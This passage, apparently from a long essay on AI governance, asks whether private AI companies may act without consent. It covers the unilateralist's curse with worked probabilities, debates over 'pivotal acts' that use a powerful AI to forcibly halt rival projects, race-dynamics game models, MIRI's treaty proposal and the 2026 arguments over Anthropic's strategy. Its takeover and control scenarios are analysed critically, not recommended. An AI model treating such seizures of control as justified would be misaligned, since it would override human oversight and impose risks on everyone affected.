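| Openness: gives reasons and lets outsiders challenge its goals and who holds it to account | Depends on whether it publishes its evidence and its reasons | Fails if its criteria are secret |
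| Independent outsiders who check and interpret the information | Needs researchers with access to the tests | Needs auditors whom it cannot dismiss |

Buchanan and Keohane say that the more fully an institution satisfies the requirements of acceptability, benefit and integrity, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution satisfies them, so under their standard, persistent secrecy is a reason to presume it illegitimate. Openness is difficult in AI because publishing test results could help an attacker. A company could show the sensitive parts to a few cleared inspectors, but it would need a reason for hiding the rest.

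Being accountable to somebody isn't enough either. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors rather than to the people its decisions affect. An AI company that answers to its investors has the same defect.

They also warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution has a duty simply because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Safety-minded companies are prone to making this assumption about themselves. A company may be the only organisation able to decide who uses its model, and people may reasonably ask it to be careful, but neither fact makes it the proper body to decide which hospitals a country protects.

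### What can anyone say to the people under it?

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005) argues in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* that the first job of politics is to provide order, safety and trust, and that a state that terrorises its subjects has become part of the problem it was supposed to solve. Williams thinks a state must therefore offer each person it claims authority over a justification that goes beyond its ability to coerce them. He calls this the basic legitimation demand. Ancient Sparta didn't try to meet it with the Helots, whom it enslaved and its officials openly treated as enemies, and a Helot revolt was simply an attempt to fight back. Critics accuse Williams of slipping moral assumptions into this account, but Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, argues that they have misread it.

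The agency can justify itself to the company by explaining the danger, presenting the evidence, and pointing to a court that can hear the company's objections. The company may remain unconvinced. Williams doesn't expect politics to produce agreement, and he remarks that a political decision means that the losing side has lost, not that it was mistaken.

The company in the second case could say that it owes the hospital no explanation, since any seller can choose its customers. This is quite a good defence of keeping the model from the public, because nobody has a right to a hacking tool and releasing the model would need more justification than withholding it. But if criminals will soon have models nearly as capable, the company also decides who goes unprotected when it picks forty organisations to protect. Owning the model is a poor justification for leaving out a hospital whose systems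 have just gone down. Seth Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2025) makes a related point about firms that run the digital systems through which people deal with each other. He argues that such power needs justification for who holds it and how they use it, as well as for what it achieves.

Williams also challenged the idea that good people with enough money could avoid all this. Geoffrey Hawthorn, who introduces the book, describes a lecture in which Williams imagined an ideal force for humanitarian intervention. Its leaders were wise and independent, generous billionaires paid for everything, and no state could resist it. The remaining difficulty was whom it would answer to. If it answered to governments, it would be back in ordinary politics, and saying that it answered to "the moral consciousness of humankind" would not solve the problem. A well-funded AI company that says it works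 for the benefit of humanity is in much the same position.

### Where the accounts disagree

On the facts so far, all five accounts, Estlund's included, give the agency the better claim, or at least a wider one. The accounts diverge if the legislature is freely elected but the agency's staff know so little that they halt runs almost at random. On Raz's account, the agency then has hardly any authority. It still has what Scharpf calls input legitimacy, but it lacks output legitimacy and fails Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit. It might satisfy Williams's demand for a while, because the company can still go to court and voters can still replace the people in charge.

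Suppose instead that the company has superb judgement but doesn't explain its decisions. Under Raz's account, it can still have authority over the partners it guides well, but Buchanan and Keohane would presume it illegitimate because of its secrecy. It would come much closer to meeting their standard and Williams's demand if it published its rules for access, gave the hospital its reasons and let an independent panel overrule it. It would still lack input legitimacy because nobody elected the panel.

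Buchanan and Keohane's standard is the most useful for judging existing institutions, because outsiders can check much of it without first agreeing on how large the danger is. Under that standard, a private company can be a tolerable stopgap. But because of the test of comparative benefit, the company's claim to legitimacy weakens as soon as a competent public body could do the job. A company that lobbied to prevent such a body from existing could hardly keep using its absence to justify its own power.

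### When there is no time to ask

An emergency is the usual excuse for acting without consent. Walzer's idea of supreme emergency is about which moral rules a leader may break, but the question here is who gets to decide. Estlund's *Democratic Authority* has an argument that might support acting without consent. Consent doesn't count if someone extracts it with a threat, so perhaps a refusal doesn't count if it is wrong to refuse. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a plane crash, tells an unhurt passenger to help the injured. The passenger refuses, but Estlund thinks the passenger is still under her authority because it would be wrong to withhold consent.

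*Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* objects that this reasoning, if it worked, would bind people to whichever procedure is best informed rather than to a democratic one. An AI company might welcome that conclusion. But the flight attendant's authority is too narrow to include choosing the airline's next chief executive, and it ends when the ambulances arrive.

Buchanan and Keohane allow that, in extraordinary circumstances, an institution might fail one or two of their substantive criteria and still be legitimate, provided that there is no feasible alternative, the outlook without the institution is grim enough, and it has the resources and political will to correct its failing. The will to correct the failing is better evidence of good faith than the grim outlook, which people who plead an emergency tend to emphasize, because an institution can show that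 will immediately, for instance by naming the body that will take over and the date.

An emergency can excuse a failure to ask only while asking is impossible, though this doesn't give a precise time limit. Scharpf makes a similar point about the euro, arguing that governments could defend their first rescue measures as a response to imminent state bankruptcies, but not the permanent rules that followed. South Africa's constitution makes a state of emergency harder to prolong over time. It ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time, and every extension after the first needs 60% of the members. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model could reasonably withhold the model that day. But it could also tell the government that day, so if it were still deciding alone who may use the model a few weeks later, it would be hard to call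 the situation an emergency.

People who act without approval often hope to get it later. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte seized power in France on 2 December 1851, arrested his opponents, and held a plebiscite less than three weeks later in which, by the official count, more than 90% of voters approved. Under Williams's "critical theory principle", acceptance doesn't count if the power that needs justifying has produced it, so the vote did little to legitimise his rule. Later approval counted for more in Abraham Lincoln's case. In the spring of 1861, while Congress wasn't sitting, he enlarged the army and allowed detention without trial on his own authority. Congress approved the military orders that August but didn't authorise the detentions until 1863, which suggests it felt free to say no.

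If people know what an institution did and are free to refuse, their approval afterwards can give it the right to continue, and may be a good reason not to punish anyone. It can't give the institution a right that it lacked when it acted. Estlund rejects John Locke's claim that people consent to a government just by enjoying its benefits, because the point of requiring consent is to let them decide whether to be under its authority. Approval afterwards comes too late for that. It is also biased, because people will approve of a gamble with everyone's lives only if it succeeds. An institution that plans to act first and ask for approval later should therefore choose an action it can undo, such as imposing a pause or locking a model, so that people can still refuse.

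## Should one group be prepared to act alone?

A group that plans to act without consulting others is seldom the only one able to act. Several companies may make the same dangerous discovery, and several countries may be able to run the same risky programme. The one most optimistic about the idea then decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even when everyone is well-meaning, equally competent and free of bias.

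One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. In the 1850s many people could have imported them, but hardly anyone had. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The other landowners' restraint made no difference, because one person's decision was enough to cause the damage.

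### The arithmetic of the curse

Suppose an act would leave the world worse off, with a true value of −1. Nobody knows this value. Each actor estimates it with a random error, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero.

A single actor goes wrong when its error is larger than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. If there are five actors with independent errors, the world escapes only if all five hold back. The chance of that is 0.84 multiplied by itself five times, or 42%, so somebody acts 58% of the time. In general, if each of N actors has a chance p of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is:

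P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 82%, even though none of them has become more reckless. The average of their estimates would almost always give the right answer, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a comparison with the winner's curse in auctions. The winning bidder may well have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less, so sensible bidders bid below their own estimates. Actors who face the unilateralist's curse can similarly require a bigger apparent benefit before they act. To keep the chance that at least one of five actors goes wrong at 16%, the same as for a single actor, each must go wrong only 3.4% of the time (0.966⁵ ≈ 0.84). Each must therefore wait for an estimate above about 0.83 instead of zero. With ten actors, the threshold rises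 to about 1.12.

Real actors don't know that the true value is −1, so Bostrom and colleagues also calculate the best cut-off when good and bad ideas are equally common. It is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. On their assumptions, each of four careful actors should reject about half of the ideas that look good to it. An actor's decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead, so the actor should estimate the idea's value assuming that everyone else has considered it and said no.

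### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning actors should become less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias toward acting. They could start by talking to each other, but they can't safely share the evidence if they are arguing over whether to release it, and people often still disagree after hearing everything. Each actor could instead set a higher threshold for acting without consulting the others, but this requires a good estimate of how many others face the same choice, and few people could do the calculation.

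A simpler approach is for people to keep their own opinions but let the group decide, or "comply in action, defy in thought". The group can follow an existing law or hold a vote. If its members can't communicate, each can choose to act only if they think a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias, though that member could still make mistakes. American microbiologists took a version of this approach in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

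The table applies the same model to five actors under different rules.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful act (true value −1) goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial act (true value +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | Over 99% |
| Anyone may act, but only on an estimate above 0.83 | 16% | 99% |
| One chosen member decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| All five average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
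| Anyone may veto | Under 0.1% | 42% |

Giving every member of a group a veto reverses the unilateralist's curse, because one member's misjudgment can then block a good project. A project that deserves to go ahead gets past five well-meaning veto-holders only 42% of the time, and past ten only 18%. This helps to explain why the veto mattered so much in the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for controlling atomic energy. A voluntary pause in AI development has the same weakness, since any company that doubts the pause is worthwhile can undermine it by continuing development.

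AI developers don't fit the model exactly, because their errors are unlikely to be independent. They hire from the same small pool of researchers and read the same papers. If all five made exactly the same error, somebody would act only 16% of the time, but a vote wouldn't help either. Commercial interest makes matters worse by biasing each company's estimate towards what it already wants to do. A vote among the companies would also exclude people who refused to build powerful AI because they judged it wrong, so those people would have no say in how it is used. Bostrom and colleagues make the general point that some people can't take an action only because they once judged it wrong and never acquired the means.

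The main objection to the principle of conformity is historical. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought that nobody should leak them, so the principle would apparently have told him to keep quiet about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises Bostrom and colleagues' own admission that the historical record may not favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a bias towards acting alone. They also suggest widening the vote to outsiders, many of whom might have told Ellsberg to go ahead.

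Ellsberg is a poor precedent for a group that wants to settle the future of AI by itself. He gave information to the public and let them decide what to do about the war.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that rational actors who allow for the unilateralist's curse escape most of the damage, so the curse isn't a flaw in collective action as such. That is true in the model, but an AI company working in secret may not know how many others are considering the same step. If it assumes there are none when there are nine, it will set its cut-off for acting far too low.

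### What a pivotal act is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that humanity may not survive unless somebody takes a step of this kind, which he calls a "pivotal act". The word "pivotal" originally covered any event, good or catastrophic, that would make a large difference a billion years later. By late 2021, researchers were using "pivotal act" only for good acts, which ensure that humanity survives advanced AI or make survival far more likely. In the usual version, the first group with a powerful AI it can control uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

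Yudkowsky kept the definition of "pivotal act" narrow because researchers can describe almost any project as relevant to AI safety. He compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which a red ace ends the game well and a black ace ends it badly. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome, but it wouldn't be pivotal, because the game would continue as before. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects that people have stretched the term to cover anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades.

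The narrow definition makes a pivotal act much harder to justify. A group that disabled its rivals' computers once would only delay them, because they could buy more. It would have to keep stopping them, at least until somebody had solved the problem for good, so a single act would probably turn into a long period of rule.

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in June 2022. He argued that suitable chips are everywhere and methods keep improving, and guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If the leaders all agreed to hold back, they would only postpone this. Nor would it help if one leader built a weak, harmless system, since somebody else would build a powerful one. He concluded that while only one or a few groups have the technology, one of them must use it to prevent others from causing a disaster.

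He also said there could be no mild version, because an AI able to stop every other project would itself be dangerous. His usual example was destroying the world's AI chips. He said he didn't advocate this, and used it to show roughly how much power a real pivotal act would take. He thought every known candidate was too extreme for mainstream politics.

His premise about how the technology would spread has held up fairly well. In December 2025 MIRI's governance team published an analysis suggesting that the computing power needed to match an existing model might fall by a factor of 60 each year, much faster than many people had expected. But it doesn't follow that the developer must be the one to stop everybody else.

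### What the plan does to the planner

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had already attacked that step in April 2022, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022). He agrees that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe one, one of them probably will. But he denies that the safe project's developer should therefore shut down the others by force, which for him includes sabotage, threats and mass propaganda. Long before the company could do so, he argues, it would have built things that astonished people. It could show these to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. Critch thinks humanity should have some means of shutting down out-of-control AI, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan it.

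His most original argument is that the plan does harm before anyone carries it out. The company must hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and such people find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions. As the company grows, a new employee who voices an ordinary opinion may start to look like a traitor. If the team members ever get something powerful, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them or defend themselves.

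Employees also leave and talk, so rivals learn that the company is prepared to break into their property. They may then fear for their own safety as well as their business, and Critch expects them to hurry and take more risks. In a later post he says that chief executives should be nervous too, since an employee who would attack other companies for the greater good might also attack the one they work for.

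Critch was predicting how people would behave, not describing a company that had tried it. He thought none of the leading companies endorsed the idea, though some critics believe Anthropic's strategy would end in a pivotal act. Events have given some support to his claim about outsiders. In 2026 the US government made Anthropic restrict two models because of their hacking abilities, and employees of competing companies jointly asked Washington for help with slowing down, though neither step comes close to stopping every dangerous project in the world.

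Critch's readers complained mainly about that gap. One commenter said that people favour pivotal acts because they don't expect to persuade the United Nations, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another suggested that any strategy needs some mixture of technical and political ability, so a group with less of one needs more of the other. Critch liked this framing. A reader also objected to his phrase "legitimate" global regulation, on the grounds that the word blurred several claims and could serve as a badge for people who run institutions. Critch changed it to regulation by "a broader base of consensual actors", which at least makes clear where the legitimacy is supposed to come from.

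### Many hands instead of one

Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), agrees with Yudkowsky's earlier essay that anything able to change the whole world's course from a single place must be dangerous. Critch takes this as a reason not to try it that way. He suggests a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions bring about the change together.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system", which would combine a much more secure internet with a network of devices that could shut down equipment running a rogue AI. Creating it would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several countries and companies each set up parts of it in their own jurisdictions. Critch thinks the process would be safer, because the world would change bit by bit, and easier, because no small group would alarm people by trying to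 change everything at once, though he doesn't claim that it would succeed.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world and what they would do to countries that refused. Other readers objected that a crude detector would either shut down harmless computers or miss dangerous ones, while a precise one would need frequent updates, each of which might give an attacker a way in. One reader asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and flagged a computer in China.

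These are good objections to the immune system, but a pivotal act would raise the same questions, and the company that had just disabled its competitors would be the one answering them.

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but thought it foolish to shun people who discuss pivotal acts. He argued that when a plan involves many actors, its complexity can make its flaws harder to see, and that committees would slow down the careful developers, who would already be behind the careless ones. He also pointed out that an action can be unlikely to cause harm but still likely to be followed by it. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, it prevented whatever damage bad tests might have done, but the lack of testing did far more damage. By the same reasoning, a ban on pivotal acts might protect people from the most careful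 developer and leave them to be killed by the least careful. Bensinger said that even someone who sees a 10% chance that a pivotal act will be necessary should want people to have thought about it beforehand.

The researcher Jan Kulveit answered that the term itself narrows people's thinking. By definition it excludes, for example, a programme with a good chance of persuading a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. In nuclear power, for comparison, engineers get most of their safety from many layers of dull precautions. They don't design the plant around heroic firefighters, even though firefighters might save a failing reactor.

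Bensinger gave pivotal processes a 2–5% chance of being what saves the future, if anything does, and Kulveit gave about the same odds to a planned pivotal act. Their estimates reflected a disagreement about whether AI will become dangerous in a sudden jump or through changes that people can keep correcting.

Bensinger is right that a taboo on the subject would be a mistake, but most of Critch's argument still holds. The damage Critch describes comes from a company that intends to act alone, recruits people to help and lets its rivals find out. Scholars can study whether acting alone might ever be necessary without doing any of those things.

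### Who would hand the power back?

In 2022 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, addressed the moral objection that a few people shouldn't have so much control over everyone's future. He agreed, and would have preferred a competent worldwide collaboration. Since there wasn't one, he thought the job would fall to whoever was in a position to do it. He argued that those people should remove only the immediate danger and leave the larger questions to some healthy process with room for moral growth. To show why that room matters, he asked readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to fix their own morals in place for ever.

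He was fairly confident that this handover would go well. Once nobody could destroy the world overnight, people could take as long as they liked to decide what came next. He also thought that anyone sane and competent enough to carry out the act would probably see why they shouldn't keep the power. The serious alignment researchers he knew treated moral humility and concern for all humanity as a given.

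This places a lot of trust in the researchers' character. Technical skill doesn't imply a willingness to give up power, and the researchers might not be in charge anyway. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects the first very powerful AI systems to follow orders, and observes that people who run AI projects like power. Soares might reply that a flawed guardian is better than extinction, which is true if those are the only two possibilities.

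A group would also find it hard to remove the danger without settling other questions. Whoever prevents others from building AI has to decide what counts as dangerous, who gets an exception and when the emergency is over. They would even choose the healthy process. If the public later approved of the result, nobody could be sure that the group's power hadn't produced the approval meant to justify it, which was Williams's objection to acceptance of that kind. Soares's promise would be more convincing if a group named its successor in advance and gave that body some means of forcing the group to give up its power.

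### Would rivals race or strike first?

One commenter on Critch's second post thought a company's original plan hardly mattered, because a company with a trustworthy AI could ask the AI whether to act and would get good advice whatever it had planned. But the company's rivals would have to respond to the plan years before the AI gave that advice.

yefreitor, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a simple game to show how they might respond, in *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*. Two equally capable developers each choose whether to race or hold back. A project that races has some chance of causing a catastrophe. If it doesn't, the result is a safe AI, which each developer would rather build itself. If both race and the winner would shut down the loser, the world runs the risk only once. If both projects would carry on, it runs the risk twice.

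This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect. For each developer, a catastrophe is worth −100, no new AI is worth 0, building the safe AI is worth 30, and seeing the rival build it is worth 10. Each project has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe. The table gives one developer's expected result.

| Choice | Rival holds back | Rival races, and the winner would shut down the loser | Rival races, and both projects would continue |
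|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −17.5 | −17.5 |
| Race | −2.5 | −10 | −32.5 |

For example, the −10 is the expected payoff from a 75% chance of a safe AI, which is worth 20 on average because either developer might win, and a 25% chance of losing 100 (0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 100).

If both projects would continue, a developer does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. If the winner would shut down the loser, a developer that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Racing then adds no danger, because the world will run the risk once anyway, and it gives the developer an even chance of winning. Both developers would still do best by holding back, but only while each trusts the other to do the same. Once either expects the other to race, both can end up racing even though neither wanted to, which leaves them at −10 each.

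When the winner would shut down the loser, a race by both sides is always stable in this game, however slightly each prefers to win. Otherwise it is stable only if the chance of catastrophe is below:

(a − b) ÷ (a + b + 2)

Here a is the value of winning and b is the value of the rival winning, on a scale where a catastrophe is −1. With the numbers above, the limit is about 8%. yefreitor did the algebra by computer and admits not checking it carefully, but these results are correct.

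The same table also gives an argument for a pivotal act. If the two developers are going to race regardless, shutting down the loser reduces the expected loss from 32.5 to 10. But the expectation that somebody will do this can itself start the race.

The game simplifies by assuming that the winner can stop the loser without starting a war, and that hurrying doesn't make a project more dangerous. It also leaves out the resources that racing takes. If a winner could credibly promise to share the benefits, the gap between 30 and 10 would shrink, and at some point racing wouldn't be worth those resources. Soares's promise to hand over the power could therefore make rivals less inclined to race, provided they believed it.

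The developers may not be equal either. *Pause from Behind* models a race in which the winner either takes complete control or loses control of its AI, which then kills everyone. In the model, pausing makes extinction less likely. Under certain conditions, the developer that is behind does best to pause, because it gives up little when it would probably have lost anyway, and it improves its chance of survival. Those conditions are hard to meet if that developer expects the winner to treat it as an enemy.

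A rival that expects an attack may strike first rather than just hurry. Herd imagines several groups with AI that obeys them and can improve itself, and thinks the first to attack would probably win. A reader pointed out that a pivotal act can't be very difficult in such a world, since the winning attack would amount to one. Herd replied that the attack might succeed and still be bloody. Decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst actor might well move first, and a failed attempt might escalate to nuclear war. Herd nevertheless expects the first group in control to attempt a pivotal act, and hopes, at best, that it will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits and use as little force as possible.

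According to Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, striking first would make sense only if attack were easier than defence, intelligence counted for more than material resources, and the attacker could start without a large initial investment. Tyre thinks these conditions probably hold, but people can influence the balance between attack and defence. If defenders could reliably defeat an attack, nobody would need to strike first to be safe.

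Fear of a rival can also be mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues tell the story of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

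### From one group to a treaty

MIRI, the institute most closely associated with pivotal acts, now campaigns for a treaty. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and that its main policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that November MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would postpone superintelligence through legal bans on dangerous research and several kinds of verification.

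A pivotal act of the usual kind needs an AI that is both extremely powerful and under control, and MIRI doesn't believe that anyone could build one with present methods. That leaves stopping everyone by agreement as the main option, so MIRI's support for an agreement doesn't mean that it now shares Critch's opinion of human institutions. In the version of the draft published in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They concede that the political will doesn't exist yet. MIRI is trying to create some, and its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) lists interviews and television appearances alongside six new governance papers.

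Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026) distinguishes the predictable force behind a law from other kinds of violence. It rejects violence outside the law, partly because stopping one company, one researcher or even one country's data centres wouldn't change where the world was heading. It calls instead for a global treaty restricting the specialised hardware used to train and run the most advanced AI.

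He also doesn't want an exemption for companies with better intentions. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, he told the New York Times that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better. He thought the law should treat them all the same.

The questions he put to Critch in 2022 now apply to his own proposal. Somebody would have to inspect the world's data centres and deal with countries that refused to join. MIRI's governance team discussed such countries in a post in November 2025. A memo that MIRI updated in October 2026 collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures to show that China is willing to discuss global rules. A treaty that needs every country to sign also faces the curse in reverse. If ten countries each had an independent 84% chance of recognising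 a good agreement, the chance that all ten would sign would be only about 18%. A coalition that can start without everyone has much better odds, but its members have to decide how much force they would use against a country that stays out and keeps building.

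## Should safety-minded companies race to hold the lead?

A treaty could take years to negotiate, and AI companies aren't waiting for one. Some of their leaders would like the whole field to slow down, but argue that while the race lasts, everyone is safer if careful developers are ahead. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, is the company most closely identified with this view. In the autumn of 2026, some of the sharpest criticism of Anthropic came from people who share its fears about AI.

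### Why build what you fear?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why the company was founded. He argues that if careful people refuse to build AI, humanity loses the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore looked for a "middle way". In what Amodei calls a "race to the top", it would show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and its rivals would then have to compete on safety.

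In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk of building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If many groups can build powerful AI, he thinks, how they build it matters enormously.

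Anthropic's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* gives a more practical reason, which is that researchers need access to very capable models. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in such models, and some safety methods work only on large ones. Outside researchers get access only when a company allows it, as OpenAI did for METR.

A company at the frontier can also influence its rivals. It can more easily persuade them that a precaution is affordable if it already takes that precaution itself. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable policies by May 2024. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because the British government had also asked companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

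The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a fuller and more troubled version of the case when he left the funder Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says a frontier company is unusually well placed to share its safety research, publish demonstrations of alarming behaviour, and press for regulation or a pause with detailed knowledge of the technology. It could also switch a large amount of AI labour to safety research at the right moment. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he admits that this depends on what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing.

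But Carlsmith also sees a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future, and thinks Anthropic might play an important part in causing that. He knows of no adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He says the best plan he could work out amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits justify the risk at present, so he thinks the only viable excuse for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else will build it anyway. He believes no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

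He still doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone. He argues that some competitors say they would continue whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic couldn't count on others to match its restraint. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race and do only advocacy and public safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He is wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it acting at great cost to its business. This reservation is serious because a company that uses its lead to work on safety gives up sales.

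### What Coxon's colleagues confirmed

Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on 7 September 2026, after three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't really absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

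Two colleagues who still worked there backed up much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

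These statements are good evidence of what people inside the company believe, since both men had reasons to keep quiet, but they don't prove that the danger is as large as Hubinger thinks. They also expose a gap in the case for holding a lead, because extra time is more valuable to a company that knows what to do with it, and by Hubinger's account Anthropic doesn't yet know.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares of MIRI says he isn't sure what a company should do if it really can't stop the race and thinks it can develop AI more safely than its competitors. But he argues that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He complains that when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in a September interview whether he believed AI could kill everyone, Amodei instead insisted that Coxon's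 concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that account almost immediately.

### The argument against stopping alone

Coxon urged other researchers to follow his lead. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks this kind of advice has become too popular among people worried about AI. His essay *Against SURA* calls it SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Under his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Their worried employees must also quit, including those who work on safety, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others carry on.

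Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a pause that every government and company agrees to. Plan C applies if that fails. As Vitalik Buterin summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the safety-minded companies race ahead and widen their lead over everyone else. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last possible moment before the others catch up.

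In Mowshowitz's account, Alexander argues that Plan A is the best outcome but probably won't happen, so a large share of humanity's chances lie with Plan C. Plan C needs careful people inside the leading companies. If they all leave, the companies still in the race will be the ones that worry least. Alexander also thinks SURA would make Plan A less likely.

Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Let p be the chance of a global pause, a the chance of avoiding catastrophe if there is one, and c the chance of avoiding it under Plan C. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is:

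pa + (1 − p)c

Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would work 90% of the time, and that without a pause, Plan C would work 50% of the time. The overall chance of success is 54%. Suppose the careful companies then stop alone. Their example doubles the chance of a global pause to 20%, but their absence cuts Plan C's chance of working from 50% to 45%. The overall chance is still 54%, because the 5-point loss in Plan C cancels out the doubled chance of a pause.

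The result changes if Plan C was unlikely to work anyway. If it had only a 10% chance, and stopping cut that by the same proportion, to 9%, stopping alone would raise the overall chance from 18% to about 25%. People who think current methods have almost no hope of controlling superintelligence therefore tend to favour SURA, and they and Alexander can both be reasoning correctly from different beliefs.

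Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI closely, agrees that Plan A may well fail and calls this Alexander's best point. He disputes most of the rest. He says the world should prepare for both plans, but this doesn't mean each person or group has to. He grants that an extreme campaign to make every careful company stop could damage Plan C, but he considers one more researcher quitting and explaining why a much smaller step. He expects reasonable steps of that kind to help both plans, raising p in the formula and probably c as well.

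Coxon's resignation gives him some support, because it led Hubinger and Marks to state their fears in public. But it also supports Alexander, since Hubinger and Marks could speak as current employees only because they had stayed.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one leading company announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on making models more capable. The company would move the staff to safety research and products, and would resume training if others didn't follow.

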